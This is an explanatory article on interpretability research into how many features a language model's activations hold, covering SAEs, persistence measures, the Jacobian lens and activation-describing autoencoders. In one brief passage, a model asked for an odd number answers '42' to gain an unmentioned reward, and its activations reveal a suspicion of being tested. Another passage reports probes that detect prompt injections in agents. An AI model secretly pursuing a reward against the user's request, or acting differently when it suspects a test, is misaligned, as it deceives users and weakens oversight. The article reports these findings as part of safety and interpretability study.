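In one sense, a single activation contains all of the earlier text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so the last activation identifies the whole text, up to the model's maximum input length.

The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set so thin that random starting values have zero probability of landing in it. Finding one set of parameters that gives the two texts different activations rules out the first case. For example, if the texts first differ at token 7, one can set an attention head to copy token 7 to the last position. The final step shows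 that ordinary training never moves the parameters into the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activation.

But the theorem requires only that the activations differ, however slightly. With unlimited precision, one active feature (an L0 of 1) would be enough to identify a text of any length, because the decimals of its value could encode each token in turn as a five-digit number.

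Computers round numbers, so the theorem can't hold exactly for long texts. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 64,000 bits. At the 16.6 bits per token calculated earlier, there are more possible texts than possible vectors once the texts are longer than about 3,850 tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues can also recover a text in practice, but their algorithm uses the activations at every position. For example, once it has the first four tokens, it tries candidates for the fifth until one reproduces the fifth activation. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. The result therefore doesn't set a minimum number of active features. That number depends on how much of the earlier text has its own directions in the vector.

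### Intrinsic dimension rises with position

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, provide the main evidence that activations hold more information as a text goes on. They ran Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on a varied collection of texts. For each position, such as token 100, they took the activations at that position in many texts, scaled them to length 1 and estimated their intrinsic dimension as

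*D* = 1 / average of (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)²

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activations from two different texts and the average covers all pairs. The product *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the activations are spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, two of them share a direction with probability 1/*k*, so the average is 1/*k* and *D* is *k*.

The dimension rose steadily with position in both models. When the researchers shuffled the activations within each text, so that "token 100" could come from anywhere in it, the dimension was nearly constant across positions. They conclude that activations become denser over time and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies with context.

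The dimension seems to increase only modestly with position. In the conference version of the paper, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) plot it for positions 20 to 500, on a scale marked from about 90 to 120 for one model and from 300 to 500 for the other. If models kept every feature they activated, the increase would probably be closer to 25-fold.

#### Does a higher dimension mean more active features?

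The measure compares activations from many texts, whereas the activation claim is about one vector, so the measured dimension can be completely unrelated to the number of features active in that vector. Suppose a model has 1,000 perpendicular features and each text activates a random selection of them, all equally strongly. The table gives the dimension from the formula above, first if features can only be positive and then if they are equally likely to be positive or negative.

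| Active features in each activation | Dimension, positive values only | Dimension, positive or negative values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 925 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 93 | 1,000 |

More active features lower the dimension when the features' values are positive, because any two activations then have more features in common, but they make no difference when the signs are mixed. Lubana and colleagues derive their interpretation by assuming that the features' values are close to uncorrelated, as in the last column. Under that assumption, *D* estimates how many features are in use across all the texts. It equals the number active in one vector only if every text uses the same features in varying amounts.

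A more likely reason for the increase is that contexts become more varied. At token 20, many texts are still in a title or an opening sentence, but by token 500 each is well into its own subject. The dimension could therefore rise even if every activation had exactly 50 active features.

The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so any component that all activations share affects the result. If such a component makes up 10% of the activations' squared length, the dimension can't exceed 100. If its share falls to 9%, the limit rises to 123, even though the model represents nothing more.

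The shuffled comparison can't distinguish these explanations. After shuffling, every position has the same mixture of early and late activations, so the dimension will be flat whatever caused the original increase. The result is weak evidence that the number of active features grows. A more direct test would place the same sentence after 0, 100 and 1,000 tokens of related text and count the active entries at its last token, using an SAE that doesn't fix that number.

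### How much of an activation does the context explain?

Lubana and colleagues also measured how closely a weighted sum of earlier activations could match the current one. With 500 earlier tokens, the best such sum explained up to 80% of the variance. The curves they fitted to the results for the two models give about 25% at token 10, 55% to 59% at token 100 and 71% to 76% at token 500.

Some of the explained variance is automatic, because any 500 vectors can reproduce part of an activation. The conference version therefore includes baselines that use random directions or the first token. On average, 500 random directions would explain 22% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B (500/2,304) and 12% in Llama 3.1 8B (500/4,096). The measured values are far higher, so activations clearly overlap with their context.

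Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because activations from any two English texts have a lot in common, such as directions for grammar and frequent words. Five hundred activations from an unrelated text would be a stricter comparison and might explain much more than 22%.

The researchers also chose the weights using the current activation itself, so the fit looks better than a prediction would. When they trained a module to build each activation from a learned mixture of earlier ones, it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance.

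The overlap also does not show that the model carried information forward. A page about eggs mentions eggs repeatedly, so the words themselves could activate the same features each time.

### What SAEs assume about time

Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately, and Lubana and colleagues work out what this implies. Training adds up the sparsity penalty over all tokens. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses what one expects before seeing the data: a code with total penalty *p* has a prior probability proportional to e^(−*p*). Because the total is a sum over tokens, this probability is a product:

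e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ)) = e^(−*p*₁) × e^(−*p*₂) × … × e^(−*p*ₜ)

A product of identical factors means that the tokens are independent and have the same distribution. Under this assumption, the expected number of active SAE entries is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

In practice, only TopK SAEs fix the number of entries used at each token, while other types can use more at some tokens than at others. The proof shows that SAEs have no built-in assumption that more features are active later in a text, but it doesn't rule out that most types could detect more there.

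Suppose that the activations close to a given one vary in *m* independent ways, but the SAE may use only *K* entries, with *K* less than *m*. Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with low error must then switch between different sets of entries for activations that are almost identical. Any fixed set of *K* entries can rebuild only a flat region with *K* dimensions, which is too few to follow the variation.

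For example, nearby activations might vary both in how formal the text is and in how far through a recipe it is. A single entry can only move the rebuilt activation along a line. To follow both kinds of variation using one entry at a time, the SAE has to switch entries, so a small change in formality can look like a change of feature. The section after next discusses such errors.

The *m* in this proof is the local dimension, meaning the dimension around one activation. The measured values of 90 to 500 come from comparing many texts, so they can't be used for *m*. Local dimension also isn't a count of features. For example, the character count described earlier lies along a curve, so its local dimension is 1, but the curve spans about six dimensions and two entries are usually active.

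### Separating carried information from new information

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part. An attention layer builds the predictable part by mixing information from earlier tokens. An SAE then uses a few entries to encode the remainder, which is the new part. The sparsity limit applies only to that part.

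In tests on stories, web text and code, the predictable part made up 74% to 80% of the rebuilt activation by length, but by itself explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The new part explained 64% to 66%. These results are consistent with a predictable part that is large but changes slowly, since a nearly constant component adds to a vector's length without adding much variance.

The number of features in the predictable part depends heavily on the counting method. About 2,000 dictionary entries are used mainly for the predictable part, and about 8,000 mainly for the new part. Over the course of a text, the predictable part varies along only 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the new part.

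Neither figure is a good count of carried features. The method does not discourage spreading one property over a hundred entries, so 2,000 is probably too high. The number of directions could be too low, because a text that stays on one subject produces similar predictable parts at every token, however many features those parts contain.

One experiment shows that information from the context affects the model's output. The researchers assigned words to the nine points of a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-word list made by moving at random between neighbouring points. The layout does not appear in the training data, so the model could infer it only from the list. For four of the nine words, replacing the predictable part at the last token with that of another word shifted the model's predictions towards the other word's neighbours.

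The balance also changes with depth. About four fifths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers drop context that would interfere with the next prediction, which would fit the earlier evidence that the number of active features falls near the end of a model.

### Persistent SAEs

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied individual features. They took ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and measured how much of the activation still pointed in a feature's direction some tokens after the feature had been active. Their measure of persistence after τ tokens is

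*R*(τ) = (average τ tokens later − overall average) / (average when active − overall average)

where each average is of the activation's component in the feature's direction. If this component averages 2 overall, 10 when the feature is active and 4 ten tokens later, then *R*(10) = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25.

As a control, the researchers made shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources, so each sentence made sense but the document had no continuing subject. In natural documents, persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In shuffled documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. According to the fitted curves, persistence after 64 tokens is about 26% of its value after one token in natural documents and 2% to 3% in shuffled ones.

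This is good evidence that features persist because of the document as a whole, not just the current sentence. It doesn't show whether the model carries the information forward or recomputes it from each new sentence, because shuffling prevents both.

#### The update rule

A Persistent SAE gives each dictionary entry a state that can last from one token to the next. If *a*ₜ is the entry's new activation at token *t*, its state is

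*h*ₜ = λ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*a*ₜ

The SAE learns a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each entry. A high λ makes the state change slowly, while a low one keeps it close to the current token. The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from the states.

The table follows three invented entries through the tokens "eggs" and "cost", with all states starting at zero.

| Entry | λ | New activation at "eggs" | State at "eggs" | New activation at "cost" | State at "cost" |
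|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| The word "eggs" | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| The word "cost" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

Only one new activation occurs at "cost", but three states are above zero. If the next token brought no new activations, the cookery state would then be 1.28 and the "eggs" state 0.09.

Luo and colleagues aimed for 20 new activations per token, and the trained SAEs averaged about 22. On average, 476 states were non-zero for Pythia-160M and 560 for Gemma 2 2B. Between 50% and 70% of the states' total size came from the previous token.

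Most of these non-zero states are tiny. Under the update rule, a state shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the count depends partly on when the computer rounds very small numbers to zero. To check how many states matter, the researchers kept only the largest ones.

| States used per token | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.1% | 68.9% |
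| 40 | 93.1% | 71.8% |
| 80 | 93.3% | 72.5% |
| All | 93.3% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary BatchTopK SAE, about 20 entries | 93.1% | 72.9% |

The largest 80 states do as well as all of them, so the 476 and 560 are not evidence of hundreds of active features.

#### How long do states last?

Most learned values of λ are low. The median for Pythia-160M is about 0.13, so a typical state loses about 87% of its value in one token. One of the slowest entries for Gemma 2 2B, which responds to text about cosmology, has a λ of 0.918 and loses half its value in about eight tokens. Slow entries usually respond to a subject, whereas fast ones respond to a particular word or piece of code.

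Slow entries can still reflect much older text. Luo and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe to detect an injection at its last token, then applied it to later tokens. The probe's accuracy fell towards chance when it used fast entries or ordinary SAEs, but the slowest 1% of entries gave a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later.

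A state stores old activations by design, so this alone wouldn't show that the model's own vector still contains the signal. But at a λ of 0.918, almost nothing would be left after 350 tokens. Unless the relevant entries have a λ much closer to 1, new activations, which come from the model's current vector, must have renewed the signal. The researchers also think that both stored states and renewed activations contribute.

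### Temporal and turn-averaged SAEs

Two related methods look for slowly changing features without estimating how many the model carries. A Temporal SAE, as Luo and colleagues describe it, reserves part of its dictionary for high-level features and trains them to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. In their version, this part was 20% of the dictionary, and its entries were not clearly more persistent than the rest. (The conference version of *Priors in Time* uses the same name for Temporal Feature Analysis, which is a different method.)

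Der and colleagues average a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the result. This SAE describes each turn with about 128 entries, however long the turn is. In one example, an answer wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active entry for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE had active entries only for digits and numerical reasoning.

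A turn's average also includes tokens that come after the current one, so it can't measure what the model has carried so far, but one comparison is still relevant. Der and colleagues built a version that used 64 entries for the turn's average and 64 for each token's difference from it. Its error on individual tokens was 21%, compared with 16% for an ordinary SAE with 128 entries per token. This division would probably have worked better if most of the features at each token were context shared by the whole turn, although training the two halves separately may also have hurt it.

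### Few features added, many carried?

The two claims could be reconciled if each token adds only a few features but many earlier ones stay active. In a steady state, the average number of active features is the number added per token times the average number of tokens each stays active. Suppose each token adds 20 features, and 19 last for one token while one lasts for 300. The average number active is 19 + 300 = 319. A small share of long-lasting features could therefore make the activation claim false even though each token adds about as little as the text claim suggests.

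The reconstruction results count against the idea that each token carries hundreds of features from earlier text, though the persistence measurements make it plausible. If there were hundreds, an ordinary SAE with 20 entries couldn't represent them all. A Persistent SAE should then reconstruct activations much better, because carried features don't count toward its limit on new activations, but it does about equally well. Temporal Feature Analysis, whose predictable part is also unlimited, explained 73% to 79% of the variance in Lubana and colleagues' tests, compared with 72% to 79% for BatchTopK.

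Luo and colleagues tested this more specifically by adding an ordinary SAE's activations from earlier tokens to its reconstruction of the current token, with a separate fitted weight for each entry. Using the activations from one token earlier removed less than 1% of the remaining error in both models, and using those from 16 tokens earlier removed only about 0.02% in Gemma 2 2B. Activations from shuffled documents didn't help at all, so this very small effect is real.

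These results could mean that models carry only a few features at a time, and that an ordinary SAE detects them afresh at each token. They could also reflect the limits of the methods. A Persistent SAE assumes that a feature keeps its direction and fades at a fixed rate, but attention can change the direction of the information it copies. The word "eggs" and the fact that eggs were mentioned earlier may be separate features. And in Gemma 2 2B, all of Luo and colleagues' SAEs leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, which could include a lot of context.

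An average could also hide large differences between tokens. Slow entries become active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast entries at nouns. This agrees with the evidence that models summarise sentences at full stops, so carried features may be concentrated at a few tokens.

Larger models may carry more of the earlier text forward. Across seven Pythia models, the median λ rose from about 0.13 with 160 million parameters to 0.34 with 12 billion. Even at 0.34, a typical state keeps only 4% of its value after three tokens. However, the largest of these models is still small by current standards.

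## How many unwritten concepts could the model put into words?

Some of what an activation holds beyond the text is easy to name, such as Texas in the Dallas sentence or a planned rhyme. Few readers would think to mention other parts, such as the position within a sentence. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for putting the contents of activations into words. One produces a list of single words, and the other a few paragraphs of prose.

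### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They mostly study Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they build the lens in three steps:

1. They calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one token would change the model's final activations at that token and every later one. The result is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian.
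2. They average these matrices over many pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.
3. They multiply the average by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token.

In symbols, the averaged matrix for one layer is

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

where *h*(*t*) is the activation at that layer and token *t*, and *f*(*t*′) is the final activation at the same token or a later one. If *W* is the scoring matrix, *WJ* has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the activation space of that layer. Multiplying an activation by the row for "orange" gives a score for how strongly the activation disposes the model to say "orange".

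Averaging across passages separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. For example, a small push towards Texas might raise the score of "Texas" by 1 in each of ten passages, and the score of "Austin" by 6 in only one of them, where the answer is a capital city. The averages would be 1 for "Texas" and 0.6 for "Austin", so the lens would rank "Texas" first.

Because the directions overlap, a word can score high even when its direction isn't a separate part of the activation. If the direction for "orange" is (1, 0) and the one for "lemon" is (0.8, 0.6), an activation of (5, 0) scores 5 for "orange" and 4 for "lemon", although it consists entirely of the "orange" direction. To get a list with less repetition, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues look for a small set of directions that, added together in positive amounts, come as close as possible to the activation.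 In this example, that gives five times "orange" and no "lemon".

The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be written as such a sum with at most *k* directions. Without this limit, everything in the activation could count as part of the J-space, because there are more word directions than dimensions, and together they can usually reproduce any activation exactly. The researchers call their choice of *k* "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, usually keeping it to 25 or fewer.

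### How large is the J-space?

The researchers count how many word directions are active at once by adding directions to the sum one at a time. Each addition reduces the remaining error, usually by less than the one before. They do the same with random directions and stop counting when the next word direction would reduce the error by less than the next random one.

By this measure, almost no word directions are active in the first third of the layers. The median number active then rises to about 25 and stays near that level through the middle layers, though the number varies with the context.

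Choosing the number this way is better than fixing *k* in advance, but the result still depends on the control. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which may be part of the reason word directions fit them better than random ones do. A control with the same uneven variation would probably give a lower count.

The researchers then set *k* to the median count at each layer and measured how much of the variance in activations the word directions explain. They subtracted the share that random directions explain, because the best of many random directions can fit an activation fairly well by chance. For example, the best 25 out of 100,000 would explain roughly 8% of a vector of 4,000 numbers. After the subtraction, the word directions never explained more than 10% of the variance.

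A larger *k* would increase the share before the subtraction, but probably not after it. Past the point where the count stops, each added random direction explains more than each added word direction, so the difference between the two totals shrinks. The 10% figure is therefore close to the most this method could give, and a low *k* is not the reason it is small.

A small share of the variance doesn't by itself mean a small share of the features, because some features are much stronger than others. A separate test checked whether each SAE entry's direction points mainly towards a few words. At most about 15% of entries had such a direction at any layer, leaving out those that simply promote the next token. In the second half of the middle layers, these entries were active less often than average. If an SAE used 100 entries at a token in those layers, we would therefore expect fewer than 15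 of them to belong to the J-space.

The other entries include one each for the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. These resemble the bookkeeping features described earlier.

#### Twenty-five words or one idea?

The 25 active directions may not represent 25 separate concepts. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". These could all be parts of one idea about the sea.

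The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words were among the lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at a time, and only one or two were at a single layer.

When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few. (More than 25 can be present because different layers can have different top 25s.) The model can't have been remembering words it hadn't read, so the lens was probably detecting the category through its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

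The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the study, therefore suspect in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the figure of 25 is inflated. They suggest that the active words may describe different aspects of one object or scene. From the lists, they estimate one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six overall.

The list test is good evidence that 25 words can amount to far fewer ideas. But it measures how many unrelated words from a list the model keeps active, and the model can look back at the list. "One or two" might be too low for a token where the model has to combine several ideas.

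### Copying a sentence about a painting

A copying task provides the clearest evidence that an activation can contain more than the words being written. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, then applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

At many layers, the top word was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared. The lens also listed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the instruction more generally. It switched to "edly", the token that completes "crookedly", only in the last few layers.

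In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly". The model wrote the same sentence both times, and by the AMR rules that sentence expresses about five concepts, none related to fruit or arithmetic.

Citrus fruit is arguably not an unwritten concept, because the instruction that mentions it is also part of the text. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, so some of the effect may be ordinary context carried forward. But "nine" is an intermediate result that appears in neither the instruction nor the copied sentence.

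The experiment shows that the words being written don't determine which features are active. It doesn't show that the total number of active features rises, because citrus fruit could have replaced another concept the model would have represented.

Some concepts seem to make each other less likely to appear at the same token. When the instruction named both citrus fruits and farm animals, where a word for one appeared, a word for the other also appeared 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they had no effect on each other. But with a fruit and a sum, the figure was only 9%, compared with an expected 29%. For example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". So the number of unwritten concepts at one token may depend on what the model is doing with them.

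### Swapping Spanish for French

A second experiment suggests that a model can represent the same fact in more than one way. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage that never mentions its language, followed by a question or a request. They swapped the amounts of the "Spanish" and "French" directions at the tokens of the question and left the rest of each activation unchanged.

| Request | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
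|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, but the swap affected only tasks that required the model to name the language or reason from it. The model must have used other information about the language when it continued in Spanish.

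A reader would count "Spanish" as one concept, but the model has at least two separable representations of it. These may be in different activations, because the researchers changed only the question tokens and the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the passage.

Another test avoids this problem by measuring both kinds of information at the same tokens. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. This instruction made "python" much stronger in the lens. They also used a probe that distinguishes real Python code from other code, with its J-space component removed. The instruction barely changed the probe's result, although real Python code changed it a lot.

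The same pattern held for tense, parts of speech and capital letters. In the opposite case, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected the tense probe even though "past" ranked low on the lens's list. This is good evidence that one vector can represent a property of the text outside the J-space and, separately, a word for that property or a different one inside it.

The task also affects which properties enter the J-space. When Claude had to continue a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it correctly answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions.

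The researchers then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties. The two answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. Since the model keeps a character count whether or not it is asked about it, the question seems to add a second version that the model can name. The number of nameable concepts active for the same passage can therefore depend on the question.

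### What survives without the J-space?

To see how much the model relies on nameable concepts, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions from the activation at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent it from answering.

With the J-space removed over the widest range of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still do several tasks about as well as before:

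- answering multiple-choice questions;
- finding an answer stated in a passage;
- judging whether a text is positive or negative;
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Its accuracy on two-step questions like the Dallas example fell almost to zero. It was also worse at translating, summarizing, making analogies and writing sonnets than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, probably because it could read intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space.

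Removing the J-space changed most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had inferred, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist. Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but more generically.

The model therefore seems to do most of its basic language processing with features outside the J-space. Even a complete list of the concepts it could name would leave out nearly all of these features. But the removal covered only ten directions per token, while about 25 are typically active. It also removed part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with those ten. The results show which tasks depend on the strongest word directions, but not how many features remain.

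Even a concept with a simple name lies mostly outside the J-space. The researchers recorded the activation after requests such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 word directions explained only 6% to 7% of the variance in what was left. But this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

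The remainder could contain many features, such as features for facts about France or for how its name is used. Counting France as one nameable concept may therefore understate how many features the model uses to represent it.

### Describing an activation in prose

The rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 used a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences and so isn't limited to a list of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they are studying. The first copy receives the activation in its prompt in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and has to reproduce the activation.

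Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a small error and adjusts the second copy to reduce that error further. On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance. This is far more than the J-space explains, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second copy can fill in details from what it has learned about activations.

The descriptions can include things the model never writes. In one test, the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "42" without mentioning the reward. The descriptions mentioned the reward, a suspicion that this was a test, and both odd and even answers.

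When the researchers edited the description as in the rhyme experiment, changing the reward to a penalty, the model gave odd answers more often. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, though small changes to the prompt also had large effects in this test.

#### What does the length of a description show?

A description typically contains four or five short paragraphs, but this format comes from the prompt and the training, so it doesn't show that an activation contains four or five main ideas. The prompt specifies "4-5 text snippets". In the first stage of training, the networks learned from summaries by another Claude model, which had instructions to list the four or five features most useful for predicting the next token, and the style persisted through the rest of training.

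The descriptions are also limited to 500 tokens. At the 16.6 bits per token calculated earlier, 500 tokens could carry up to 8,300 bits. Specifying 100 active features out of a million takes at most 1,468 bits, so a description could in principle specify several hundred. Ordinary prose of that length carries far less information, but we can't conclude from the length limit alone that only a few features are active.

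A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the description mentions most of the features. If the description mentions a French recipe, the second network can fill in features for ingredients, instructions and the French language, since the activation probably has those too. A few words could therefore restore dozens of features that usually occur together.

Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences made the reconstruction substantially worse, while paraphrasing them, translating them into French or reordering their paragraphs made little difference. The activations therefore seem to contain more than a short summary could convey, even if the number of paragraphs is arbitrary.

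Counting the claims in a description wouldn't work either, because many of them are false. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see which ones mattered to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims harmed it more than deleting false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. An invented detail can therefore carry some real information about the theme. These differences were too noisy to reliably separate the real contents of an activation from the invented ones.

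### Concepts without a single word

The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, so its limitation is the opposite of prose's. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A concept with no short name might not appear at all.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a network that describes activations in short phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after the activations were rescaled so that every direction varied equally. The rescaling makes this figure hard to compare with the 10% for single words, but the result suggests that a richer vocabulary could make considerably more of an activation nameable.

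At most tokens, the phrases were likely continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they were more often comments on the situation. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models collect information at these points.

The lens may have a word for a concept but not the direction the model uses for it. In one test, researchers swapped one country for another and checked whether answers about its capital, language and so on changed to match. They did in 42 of 48 cases. The same test with small numbers failed in all 48, although doubling the strength of the swap helped in some other categories. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them there in directions that don't match the number words. In the second case, the lens would give the wrong count.

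The lens also lists concepts but not the relations between them. The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show whether the model represents that a spider has eight legs. AMR's count of concepts leaves out such relations too, but a model may need extra features to represent them.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that these errors can go in both directions. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can each have their own direction, so one concept could count several times. But a concept such as "sheepdog" may have no direction of its own, which would make the count too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

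Butlin and colleagues also question whether the J-space is a single store. The word "workspace" in the original title refers to a theory in which many separate processes share a small amount of information. They accept that Claude has a set of representations that are unusually easy to report and reason with, but they don't think there is enough evidence yet that these form a unified whole. Some might be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. In that case, 25 would be the number of word directions typically active together, not a limit on how many the model could use.

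## What goes wrong if interpretability tools assume too few active features?

If 100 features are active at a token and an SAE may use only 20 entries to describe it, the SAE can miss the weaker features. Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show that a tight limit can also change what those 20 entries stand for.

### Why a tight limit merges features

Suppose an activation can contain two features at right angles, one for cookery and one for eggs, each with the value 1 when active. Both are active on 40% of tokens, only cookery on 20%, only eggs on 20%, and neither on 20%, so an average of 1.2 features are active per token. The SAE has two entries but is allowed to use only one at a time.

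The correct dictionary has one entry pointing along (1, 0), for cookery, and one along (0, 1), for eggs. When both features are active, the activation is (1, 1), but the SAE can use only one entry at a time, so the closest it can get is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which leaves a squared error of 1.

The cookery entry could instead be a merged one pointing along (3, 2), which is three parts cookery to two parts eggs. When both features are active, the closest multiple of this direction is (1.15, 0.77), and the error is only 0.08. When only cookery is active, the closest multiple is (0.69, 0.46), and the error is 0.31.

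| Active features | Share of tokens | Error with correct entries | Error with merged entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Cookery only | 20% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Eggs only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.40** | **0.09** |

Merging cuts the average error by more than three quarters, so training favours it. If the SAE could use both entries at once, the correct dictionary would have no error and merging would have no advantage.

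This example adapts a proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in *Sparse but Wrong*, which also proves a version for any number of features at right angles, using a simplified SAE. Whenever some tokens have more active features than the limit allows, merging two features slightly reduces the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

### Tests with known features

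Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this with five features, with an average of two active at a time. One of the five, the shared feature, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, its entries for the other four features each picked up some of the shared feature.

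When the shared feature instead tended to be absent while the others were active, their entries included a negative amount of it. When there was no correlation, nothing merged. The proof doesn't explain either result, since it predicts positive merging whenever features overlap at all. This is probably because it leaves out the SAE's bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction. The bias can supply the average amount of the shared feature, so the entries only need to represent departures from that average.

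Negative merging could be common in language because most subjects rarely occur together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them correctly. With an L0 of 18, some entries mixed features but many were still right, whereas with an L0 of 5 every entry was affected. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

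### Why good reconstruction is not enough

In the 50-feature test, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than this SAE.

Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with 20 active on average. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries and an L0 of 20. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found three, yet explained about 67% of the variance.

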